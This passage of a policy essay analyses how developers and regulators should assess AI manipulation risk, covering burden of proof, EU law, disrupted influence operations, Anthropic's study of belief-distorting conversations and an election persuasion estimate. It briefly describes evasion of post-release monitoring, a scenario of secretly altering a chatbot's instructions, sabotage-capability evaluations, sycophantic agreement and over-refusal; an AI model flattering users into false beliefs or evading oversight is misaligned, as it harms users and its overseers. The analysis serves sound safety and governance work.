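Restricting a whole model can do even more harm. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google at first withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public. Everyone who would have used it for harmless work had to wait. Caution can also make a model worse after release. Google DeepMind found that Deep Think scored 9.9 percentage points below Gemini 2.5 Pro at following instructions while staying safe, and it attributed the gap to refusals of harmless requests.

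Sunstein's objection defeats a rule that bans whatever nobody has proved safe, but it is much weaker against one that makes the developer gather evidence and choose precautions in proportion to it. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle for catastrophic risks. The burden of a precaution also depends on its design. A health service can openly tell people that its chatbot is meant to encourage vaccination and would probably lose few patients, whereas a speculator who had to announce that he was betting against the bank would lose most of his audience. A developer could therefore check business customers' instructions, and require those customers to disclose when they have told a chatbot to persuade, with little burden on honest users. This would not stop a speculator who runs his own copy of a model.

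No amount of testing will settle some disagreements about precaution. In *Keep it complex* (2010), Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, distinguishes four states of knowledge by whether people know the probabilities and whether they can agree on the possible outcomes.

| State of knowledge | Probabilities | Outcomes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Known well enough | Agreed | Card fraud at a bank with decades of records |
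| Uncertainty | Unknown | Agreed | A cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity |
| Ambiguity | Known well enough | Disputed | A chatbot that wins votes for one party with true but one-sided facts |
| Ignorance | Unknown | Not fully known | Children who grow up confiding in chatbots |

The decision formula works properly only for what Stirling calls risk. Under uncertainty, an assessor can try a range of probabilities and look for precautions that are worthwhile across most of it. Ambiguity is harder for a developer to handle, because an experiment can measure how many votes a one-sided chatbot wins but not whether winning them was harmful, and campaigners legally win votes with one-sided arguments every day. Legislators, or some other body that answers to the public, have to decide what counts as harm. Where people are ignorant even of what might go wrong, it is better to require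 the developer to release the model in a way it can reverse than to demand proof of safety, which would be pointless.

These states of knowledge often overlap, and they apply to weapons too. Experts disagree about how likely a biological attack is. But they agree that thousands of deaths would be a disaster, so they can argue about probabilities without first arguing about values.

### How comparison with rivals moves the burden

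Even a developer that accepts the burden of proof can avoid much of it by comparing itself with its competitors. When Google DeepMind decides whether the risk from a model that has reached a misuse threshold is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If rivals' models are as capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

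This makes sense for many weapons. An attacker needs only one source of help, so if a rival's free model already gives novices what they need to make a pathogen, a second company's refusal protects few people. Harm from flattery or bad financial advice adds up differently, because each chatbot harms its own users. In simplified form:

harm a developer can claim to add = harm to its users × (1 − share who would suffer the same harm from a rival)

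Suppose ten companies each have a chatbot with 100 million users, and each chatbot costs its users $1 billion a year. If any one company withdrew its chatbot, 80 percent of its users would move to an equally harmful rival. Each company can then truthfully claim that it adds only $200 million of harm. These claims add up to $2 billion, but users lose $10 billion, which leaves $8 billion for which no company takes responsibility.

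The calculation is valid when a company is deciding whether to withdraw its product alone, but not when it is deciding whether to fix the product. If the company makes its chatbot less harmful and its users stay, it prevents the full $1 billion in harm. A safety assessment should therefore count all the harm to a company's own users, and consider what rivals do only when estimating whether those users would leave.

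Google DeepMind's clause also uses a different baseline from its thresholds. The thresholds measure added harm against a world without generative AI, but under the clause the company compares the model with other AI when deciding whether to accept the risk, so it can overlook the industry's accumulated effects.

The same framework allows the company to consider how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and a low rate can justify weaker safeguards. That rate is useful evidence for cyberattacks, since victims often discover that someone has broken in, but a low recorded rate of manipulation may mean only that people did not notice it. If the company treats missing reports as evidence of safety, the burden of proof returns to the victims.

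OpenAI has stricter conditions for relaxing its safeguards in response to a competitor. It must rigorously confirm that the competitor has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. The last condition prevents a race to the bottom, because two companies cannot keep loosening their rules in turn if each must stay stricter than the other. But these conditions apply only to OpenAI's tracked categories, which exclude persuasion. If a company extended them to manipulation, the condition about overall risk would be too weak, because each of ten companies could argue that its own change made no meaningful difference.

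### What the law requires an accuser to prove

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, puts most of the burden of proof on the accuser. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Authorities will normally have to prove every part of the case, because they can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

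The widower's chatbot shows how demanding this is. The authority would not have to prove that the company wanted him to quarrel with his daughter, because the article covers a technique's effect as well as its objective. But the company's lawyers could deny that agreeing with a customer is a purposefully manipulative technique. The authority would then have to show that the chatbot impaired his judgement, and that he would otherwise have kept taking his daughter's calls, even though he was already angry with her before he first used it.

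The authority would have a better chance with a large group of users. Article 5 covers harm to groups, and the words "reasonably likely" mean that the authority can act before the harm occurs. If an experiment randomly gave half of 20,000 users a less agreeable chatbot, and noticeably fewer people in that half broke off contact with relatives, the authority would not need to explain any individual quarrel. It would still have to persuade a court that the difference amounted to significant harm and that the more agreeable version used a prohibited technique.

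This standard is high for good reason. Article 5 bans a practice outright and carries some of the heaviest fines in European law. Advertisers, charities and political parties all try to influence people's decisions, and if every company had to prove that its persuasion was harmless, much ordinary advertising would become legally risky.

When a developer wants to release a new model, however, it should have to show that the risks are acceptable, because refusing permission is less severe than a fine for wrongdoing and only the developer can produce most of the evidence. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. If the company cannot write a convincing justification, it should not release the model, even though no authority could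 prove a breach of Article 5.

Even if developers must justify a release beforehand and authorities must prove harm afterwards, a manipulative product can escape both rules. The developer may accept its own thin justification, and the authority may lack the data to prove harm. Regulators could reduce this problem by linking the two rules. If a developer justified a release by promising to measure the product's effects on users and then kept no usable records, a court could hold the missing evidence against it. Courts already do this when a party destroys documents it had a duty to keep.

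### What a safety case for manipulation would have to show

The simplest kind of safety case is an argument that the model cannot cause the harm. Google DeepMind made this argument about models that might secretly work against their developers. It reasoned that such a model would need a basic understanding of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to do severe damage by sabotaging code, research or decisions. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges testing the first ability and 1 of 4 testing the second. More capable models may no longer fail these tests, but the argument was sound in form, because a model that can't complete a necessary step can't cause the harm.

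A developer cannot argue this way about manipulation, since its models already change people's minds. It has to argue instead that people cannot use that ability on a dangerous scale. OpenAI suggests claiming that the model refuses to help malicious users, that monitoring stops them before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trusted people have access. A developer cannot reserve a general-purpose chatbot's persuasive writing for trusted users, and refusal is difficult because a speculator's request for an article about a bank's losses looks much like a journalist's. Monitoring to stop misuse before it reaches a certain scale is more promising.

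A hypothetical bank with one million depositors would fail if 3 percent of them, or 30,000 people, withdrew their money on the same day. If a chatbot can persuade one depositor in 20 to withdraw, a speculator trying to cause this needs 600,000 conversations. If each person persuaded gets four others to withdraw, he needs only 120,000. A developer that could show it would detect and stop him well before 120,000 conversations about one bank would have a useful safety argument, even if it could not say exactly how panic spreads. It would need to leave a wide margin, because he could divide the conversations among several companies' chatbots. The argument would fail for a model with public weights, because the speculator could hold the conversations on his own computers, where the developer could not detect them.

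The safety case would also have to cover the widower, whose chatbot needs no attacker. Here the developer has to show that the model rarely encourages people to isolate themselves. If testers find no failures in a large number of representative conversations, a standard approximation gives:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of conversations tested

To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong, the developer would need about 30,000 test conversations with no failures. If its users held a billion conversations a week, up to 100,000 a week might still go wrong. The developer would have to say whether it considers that number acceptable and why. It would also have to show that the test conversations resemble real ones, including those that last for months.

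All of these claims depend on assumptions that readers should be able to find. Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon puts the key assumptions behind its loss-of-control assessment under their own heading, which is worth doing in manipulation assessments too. In the bank example, the assumptions would include the share of depositors a conversation persuades and how many others each persuaded depositor influences. The developer could then name the evidence that would overturn its case, such as a trial in which one person in five withdrew real money.

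Somebody other than the developer should try to refute the safety case, because a company that bears the burden of proof and also judges whether it has met that burden can be too easily satisfied. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Anthropic, according to the same review, has promised to seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. For manipulation, an outside reviewer would need to see the alert threshold and every trial the company ran, including those it chose not to publish.

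## Watching for harm after release

A developer writing a safety case has to guess how many depositors a speculator could reach, or how long the widower will go on talking to his chatbot, but after release it can observe both. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI goes so far as to conclude from this that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion), are "best addressed" by measures like monitoring deployed systems, and not by testing models beforehand.

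### Why the audience may matter more than the model

OpenAI gives almost no reasons for this view, but its investigators have found some. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user, linked to the pro-Russian network Rybar, who generated seven tweets from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them, each on a different X account. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. A persuasion test before release would probably have given the six texts similar scores. View counts don't measure how many people a tweet persuaded, but a tweet with 57 views cannot have persuaded many.

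OpenAI noticed the same thing in a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers seem to have found many of their victims through paid advertisements on social media, and testing the model's persuasiveness would not have measured their advertising budget. The harm depends on who uses the model, whom they target and at what scale, and a developer can observe these things only once people are using it.

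Google DeepMind also relies on what happens after release. It argues that manipulative models don't need very costly security because the harm is slow and society has defences against it. In practice, this argument has only kept the recommended security grade for manipulation from rising above the one for CBRN and cyberattacks.

Some evidence suggests that the social defences work. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and the campaign went ahead without it. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. No video that OpenAI found on the campaign's YouTube channel had more than four views.

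A harm's slowness helps only if somebody can still act when the harm appears. If thieves took the weights, Google could not monitor or correct their copy of the model, and platforms and journalists would have to do all the defending. Manipulation can also cause harm quickly, for example by starting a bank run that is over in a day. An assessor should therefore consider speed in each scenario rather than assume one speed for all manipulation.

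### How far influence operations have spread

OpenAI judges an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published and which runs from 1 to 6. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform and does not spread beyond its own accounts. Category 3 means the operation has reached several communities on several platforms, and Category 4 means mainstream media have picked it up. Category 5 is for operations that celebrities amplify, and Category 6 is for those that lead to a change of policy or a call for violence. None of the first five operations that OpenAI reported, in 2024, scored above 2.

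The 2026 ratings are higher. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a sham research institute that ranked countries by their "sovereignty" and flattered Russia. In October, OpenAI described two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, calls them the first high-impact campaigns the company has reported, although OpenAI had already placed two others at the low end of Category 4 in February.

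| Operation and origin | Main use of ChatGPT | Evidence of reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs, China | Social media posts | One platform, no sign of wider spread | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | Posts promoting the institute | Few views per post, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers on most Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Fish Food, Russia | Batches of posts and comments | Over 150,000 views for one tweet, but no sign of mainstream news coverage | High 3 |
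| Trolling Stone, several countries | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader | Under ten reactions to a typical Facebook post, but articles in regional Argentine news outlets | Low 4 |
| No Bell, Russia | Articles on African politics | About 3,000 followers on its largest known page, but articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Bogus Bylines, Iran | Articles, comments and internal reports | Almost 100 articles placed under false names | 4 |
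| Dark Clark, Russia | Mostly internal reports | Includes operators' claims that news outlets repeated false stories | 5 |

The scale measures where material travelled, not how many people saw it, let alone how many believed it. Trolling Stone outranks Fish Food because a few regional outlets printed its articles, though Fish Food may well have had the larger audience. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but regards their effect on public opinion as an open question.

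The ratings also cover whole operations, so they don't measure how much AI contributed. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russians behind Dark Clark mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. They also ran a front organisation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of what the front published seems to have been original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. AI may therefore have contributed less to Dark Clark, the most successful operation in the table, than to several of the operations that failed.

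Reports to a superior can reveal a campaign's budget, staff and aims, which no laboratory test could. But people who report on their own work have a reason to exaggerate it. For example, the Cambodian scammers' messages suggested that they were taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI said it could not verify the claim.

OpenAI can rate only the operations it finds, and careless operators are easier to find, so the low ratings don't show that AI propaganda mostly fails. After ChatGPT refused to help with the campaign against Takaichi, the same user came back about two weeks later and asked it to polish a progress report, which is how OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead. If the official had been more careful, OpenAI would have known only about the refused request.

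### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Influence operations have an organiser who can be caught, but some harms do not. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for such harms in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It examines what it calls disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

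One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of risk. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from grouped summaries and did not read users' conversations without permission.

Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality was the most common severe risk, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 percent of those about software development. Usually the model had agreed too readily with what the user already believed, rather than inventing something. Most often the belief was about what another person was thinking or feeling, which is close to what happened to the widower.

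Besides looking for potential harm, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that harm had followed. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 720 conversations (0.048 percent) and of regretted or misguided actions in about 270 (0.018 percent). Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to say so.

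These figures are less precise than their decimal places make them look. The rating model came within one level of the human rating more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level could turn a moderate case into a severe one. The filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. It was designed to remove users who showed malicious intent, so the speculator would not appear in the results.

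Two of the findings should worry anyone who relies on users to report problems. Most people who had adopted distorted beliefs kept them and expressed no regret. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. OpenAI says user feedback is one way it may detect a safety incident. That works for a chatbot that insults people, but the widower would have rated his chatbot highly.

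### What the logs leave out

Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time. Suppose the widower opens a new chat each evening for six months. A rater who sees any one of the 180 conversations finds a lonely man and a sympathetic reply, and marks it mild, because the harm comes from the sequence. A company could link the conversations from one account, but it would be compiling a file on a grieving man's private life. Better monitoring therefore intrudes on users' privacy in a way that better laboratory tests don't.

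Once text leaves the chatbot, the developer can see little of what happens to it. OpenAI's investigators found Fish Food's tweets by searching for exact matches, a method that would have failed if the operators had reworded the tweets or sent them to a private group. Investigators can count a tweet's views, but they have no way to ask its readers whether they believed it.

Operators can also avoid a developer's monitoring by running models on their own computers. The user who planned the campaign against Takaichi described a wider effort, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, that ran Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen this way. OpenAI's view that monitoring is the best response therefore applies only to hosted services.

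Even complete logs would lack a comparison group. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for harm became more common over the year to late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, especially after May, around the time Anthropic released two new models. The models may have become more agreeable, but users may also have come to trust AI more, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers do not claim to know which. They could have separated the effect of the models from other causes if a random group of users had stayed on the old ones.

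### Designs that would fill the gaps

After release, a company could run a randomised comparison on a scale no laboratory can match. Suppose a company with a billion users keeps a randomly chosen 1 percent of them on the old version of its chatbot for six months. It would need about 1.1 million people in each group to detect a rise in some serious problem from 0.15 to 0.165 percent of users, and the smaller group would have ten million.

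The company can tell from its logs that a user stopped mentioning his daughter, but not whether he stopped seeing her, so it should also survey both groups. If only 1 percent of the withheld group answered, that would be 100,000 people. If as many users of the new version answered, and about a tenth of people had drifted away from a close relative, the survey could detect a difference of about 0.4 percentage points between the groups. People who answer surveys differ from those who ignore them, but this distorts the comparison only if the new version changes who answers.

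Randomising individuals breaks down when influence passes between them. A depositor on the old version may still join the queue because her neighbour, on the new version, told her to. The comparison would then make the new version look safer than it is, because its harm has spread to both groups. The company could instead release the update to some towns and not others, but people in one town resemble each other, so each extra resident adds less information. In simplified form:

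effective number of people = people ÷ (1 + (people per town − 1) × similarity)

An experiment might randomize 100 towns with 1,000 users each. If 1 percent of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between towns, the 100,000 users provide about as much information as 9,100 independent ones. The experiment is still useful, but it would miss small effects that a trial that randomized the same number of users individually could find.

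In a panel study, researchers recruit several thousand people, ask them the same questions every few months about their beliefs, friendships and money, and record which chatbots they use. Because the panel follows people rather than accounts, it can include somebody who switches companies, runs an open model at home or reads AI-generated articles without knowing it. Researchers can also compare each person's answers with last year's and find changes the person has not noticed. But isolated people may be the first to stop replying, so researchers need to follow up with those who drop out rather than simply replace them.

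For influence operations, investigators could borrow a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With two companies in place of two catches:

estimated total = operations A finds × operations B finds ÷ operations both find

If OpenAI found 20 operations and Meta found 30, with 6 in common, the estimated total would be 100, of which the two companies had found 44. The method assumes that the companies search independently, which isn't quite true. OpenAI began investigating No Bell after a lead from Meta, and shared leads increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. The method also leaves out operations that one of the companies has no chance of seeing. Still, a rough estimate of how many operations went undetected would be more useful than another list of detected ones.

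Outsiders can do little of this monitoring without the companies' data. In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. The contracts allowed them to publish results that Anthropic would find inconvenient. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

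The researchers saw only categories and percentages, not the conversations. Claude sorted the conversations according to the researchers' questions, and a badly worded question could produce misleading categories that nobody outside Anthropic could check. The researchers tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some that worked well there failed on conversations with Claude's users. Anthropic also altered or removed a few categories, under 5 percent in each study, that described ways around its safeguards. The pilot is a real advance on having no access, but it cannot show what happened to anyone after the conversation, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

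### The Digital Services Act as a model

The EU has made this kind of scrutiny compulsory for the largest social networks and search engines. The Digital Services Act selects these services by their number of users rather than by a capability threshold. It requires them to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and publish the results.

Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think the EU's Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act does. The Digital Services Act lists four kinds: illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, damage to elections and civic debate, and harm to minors and people's well-being. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has those capabilities if training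 it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this approach can miss a smaller model that many institutions depend on, and they question whether large-scale manipulation is specific to the most advanced models.

The first results were disappointing. Nineteen services had to complete assessments by the end of August 2023, but most of these became public only in late November 2024, along with the first audits. By then the platforms had changed and several elections had passed. A coalition of civil-society groups that reviewed the reports in 2025 complained that companies wrote mainly about what users post and too little about how their own designs, such as recommendation systems, create risk. It also found little data on whether the companies' countermeasures worked.

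The law removed the argument over thresholds but did not solve the problem of measurement, and the audits could not solve it either. Companies chose and paid their auditors, and no agreed standard existed for how much risk to an election was too much. An auditor could check that a company had held the meetings and written the documents, but had little basis for calling its conclusion wrong.

The Digital Services Act has worked better as a way of getting evidence. After a little-known candidate unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024, the European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its internal data on election risks and opened an investigation within weeks. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Since October 2025, approved researchers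 have also had the right to request internal data from the largest platforms, whereas the groups in Anthropic's pilot needed an invitation.

The act covers a chatbot only if the chatbot, or a service that includes it, counts as an online platform or search engine. If legislators extended it to other chatbots, they could avoid the worst problems of the first round by requiring companies to withhold major updates from a random group of users and publish how that group compares with users who got the update. A company would find it harder to explain away a difference between two groups of 100,000 people than to write a vague paragraph about well-being.

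### When waiting is reasonable

How long a developer can afford to wait depends partly on how fast the harm grows. If it doubles at a steady pace, then in simplified form:

weekly harm when the developer acts = weekly harm at the start × 2^(weeks of delay ÷ weeks to double)

Suppose a developer needs 12 weeks to detect and fix a problem. In that time, weekly harm that doubles once a year will grow by about 17 percent, while weekly harm that doubles every two weeks will grow to 64 times its original size. Google DeepMind's argument from slowness is sound in the first case, provided that somebody is measuring the harm, because otherwise the problem could go undetected indefinitely.

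The other question is how much of the harm anyone can undo, which is also one of OpenAI's own criteria. A bank can refund a defrauded customer if it catches the payment in time. If the widower rings his daughter after six months of silence, she will probably answer, but after six years she may not. A slow harm can therefore start out reversible and become irreversible, so a developer that plans to wait should check well before that happens.

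A developer can reasonably release a slightly more agreeable chatbot in stages, because it controls the product and can restore the old version overnight. Promising to monitor the consequences does not justify publishing a model's weights, because the developer could not then correct any problem it found. Waiting would also fail in a bank run, because the bank would close before the investigation began.

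OpenAI's position is therefore defensible for influence operations on its own service, where banning an account usually has few drawbacks and the campaigns it has caught mostly grew slowly. It is a much weaker reason to skip tests before release. A test can show, before a billion people have a new model, that it persuades twice as many people as the old one, and monitoring can't begin until people are using it. The developer also has to decide in advance what it would do if it found evidence of harm. OpenAI names the channels through which it may hear of an incident, but it has not published what monitoring result on manipulation would make it withdraw a model or restore an earlier one.

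## An election scenario taken through every step

Suppose that two candidates are nearly level in a country where 40 million people vote. A foreign government wants one of them to win, so it pays a group to text voters with chatbots that argue for him while posing as a local campaign. An assessor at a company that has signed the EU Code, and so has to cover manipulation, could write the path as a product:

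votes gained = people contacted × share who engage × change in vote choice per conversation × share of the change that lasts until election day

Assume the other candidate would otherwise win by half a percentage point, or 200,000 votes. Each voter who switches sides closes the gap by two votes, and each new voter closes it by one. The group therefore needs to gain at least 100,000 voters, even if all of them switch from the rival.

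### Filling in the four factors

Campaigns already do this openly. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes a group that texted more than 1.1 million voters in one state and offered them a chatbot to answer their questions. A well-funded group working nationwide might contact 10 million people, but that figure is an assumption.

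Few people reply. In Wisconsin just over 10,000 did, or about 0.9 percent. A firm quoted in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. It put the response rate at 5 to 10 percent, perhaps because it sent several texts to each person or because many replies never became conversations. Advertisements do no better. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) showed 8,253 people an advertisement offering $1 to talk to a chatbot, and 73 of them wrote it at least two messages.

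*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the effect of a conversation, from experiments run during real election campaigns. Among Americans who talked to a chatbot that favoured one candidate, the share who said they would vote for that candidate rose by 1.4 points for Trump and 2.1 for Harris. In Canada the rises were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. The figures for Poland were larger, at 6 to 13 points, but they compare people who talked to opposing chatbots, so they overstate what one side could gain alone.

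Even the smaller figures may be too high for this scenario. They come from comparing the same people's answers before and after a conversation, and some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Text messages are also short, which may reduce their effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) limited an AI model to messages of human length and speed, and its effect on policy opinions fell from about 14 points to about 10.

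Much of the effect fades over the following weeks. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a 13-point shift after talking to a chatbot about immigration had shrunk to roughly 5 points about five weeks later. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) that 36 to 42 percent of the change in policy opinions remained after a month. Lin and colleagues estimated that 50 to 63 percent of the change in Americans' vote choice lasted more than a month, or 37 to 43 percent if everyone who missed the follow-up survey had changed back completely. For their broader measure of candidate preference, they estimated 34 percent, or 25 percent under the same assumption.

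| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 3.3 million | 10 million | 30 million | Assumed |
| Share who engage | 0.33% | 1% | 3% | Middle from campaigns and an advertising trial; ends assumed |
| Change in vote choice per conversation | 1 point | 3 points | 9 points | Middle from election experiments; ends set slightly beyond their results |
| Share that lasts | 10% | 30% | 90% | Middle from the cautious end of follow-up surveys; ends assumed, for conversations held very early or very late |

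The middle values give 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 × 0.3 = 900 votes, less than 1 percent of what the group needs. With the same values, the 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin changed about 90 votes, in a race that the chatbot's candidate won easily. If 50 percent of the effect lasted instead of 30 percent, the national total would rise to 1,500 votes, still far too few.

Chen and colleagues reached a much larger figure for the United States, calculating that advertising a chatbot to 130 million adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. But they counted every lasting change of opinion on college fees for immigrants as a vote. The American election experiment suggests a lasting change of about 1 point in vote choice, which would reduce their total to about 11,000 votes.

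An assessor also has to ask what the group could do without AI. Chen and colleagues put the cost of a vote at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. But they assumed that the chatbot would work as well in a real campaign as in their experiment, and that the advertisements would work only 1 percent as well, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed. At the median expert's estimate of 14 percent, a vote won by advertising would cost about $7, and the group would do better to buy advertisements.

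### How the uncertainty multiplies

Each middle value could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The group would gain 900 × 81 = 72,900 votes if all four were three times too low, and 11 if all four were three times too high. Both results are very unlikely because independent errors partly cancel out.

To find a more realistic range, treat each factor as lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve and that an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that each factor lies between its low and high values. On a logarithmic scale the widths of independent ranges combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so four equal ranges give one that is √4, or twice, as wide:

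90% range of the product = 3^√4 = 3² = 9 times either way

The group would therefore probably gain between 100 and 8,100 votes. The top of that range is 81 times the bottom, although the highest estimate for any single factor is at most nine times the lowest. Even 8,100 votes is far short of 100,000, but it would be enough in a much closer race, since overturning a margin of 10,000 votes takes only about 5,000 voters switching sides.

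The calculation assumes that the factors are independent. If the group texts more people, it will start to reach those who are less interested in politics, so the share who engage may fall, which would narrow the range. If a lively chatbot both attracts more replies and changes more minds, the range would widen. The formula also leaves out the rival campaign's response, which may be to run its own chatbots and win back some of the votes.

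### A chatbot that people already use

The group's main difficulty is that 99 percent of people ignore its texts. It would not have this difficulty if it could secretly change a popular chatbot's instructions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, warn that malicious actors who gained control of systems people rely on for political advice could use them for mass persuasion. A chatbot's owner already has that control and could do the same.

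About half of American adults report using chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). If one chatbot in the imaginary country has 10 million users who vote, and 20 percent of them discuss the election with it, there are 2 million conversations instead of 100,000. The number of people reached and the model's persuasiveness are the same as before, but the middle estimate rises from 900 votes to 18,000.

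The same uncertainty gives a range of 2,000 to 162,000 votes. The total has about a one in ten chance of exceeding 100,000, which would overturn the half-point margin. A developer could fairly say that it had ruled out an election at this margin being stolen by text message, but not by its own chatbot.

The second estimate rests on weaker evidence than the first. The people in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Users who expect a neutral answer might be easier to influence, but the chatbot would also have to argue less openly to avoid discovery, because millions of people would see its answers and journalists already test what chatbots tell voters. The formula also counts only one conversation per person, though a user may ask about the election many times. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers generally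 expect the effects of partisan media to build up with repeated exposure.

### Doubling persuasion and doubling reach

Doubling either the model's persuasiveness or the number of people contacted would raise the texting group's gain from 900 votes to 1,800, because the estimate is found by multiplying these factors. That is still far below 100,000. For the popular chatbot, doubling either factor would raise the middle estimate to 36,000 votes and the chance of overturning the result from about 10 percent to about 22 percent.

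The number of conversations can realistically vary much more than the persuasiveness of each one. Chen, Kalla and Le compared four leading models in late 2025, and the most persuasive shifted opinions about 1.6 times as much as the least. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had about 1.7 times the average effect. The number of conversations rose twentyfold when the imaginary group moved from texts to a popular chatbot, and the views of Fish Food's tweets varied by far more than twentyfold. This supports the argument of *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers have focused too much on how persuasive a message is to each person who sees it.

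A trigger based on capability alone would therefore protect poorly here. Suppose a developer requires safeguards once a model becomes twice as persuasive as today's. The rule would apply to a new model that gains the group 1,800 votes by text, but not to an existing model that gains 18,000 votes inside a popular chatbot.

The rule could also overlook small models. Hackenburg and colleagues took an open-weight model with only 8 billion parameters and used a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o. The usual test of persuasiveness also may not predict what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the chatbot versions that most increased support for a petition were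 not reliably the ones that got the most people to sign it.

A better trigger would combine the two factors:

persuasive conversations allowed before extra safeguards = tolerated votes ÷ lasting change per conversation

With a lasting change of 0.9 points (30 percent of 3), a developer that tolerated a shift of 1,000 votes would have to act at about 110,000 conversations. If its next model were twice as persuasive, that threshold would fall to about 55,000. Capability still matters under this rule, but a developer can't decide when to act from capability alone. Electoral authorities have a better claim than the developer to set the 1,000-vote limit.

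### Whether a precaution is worth its cost

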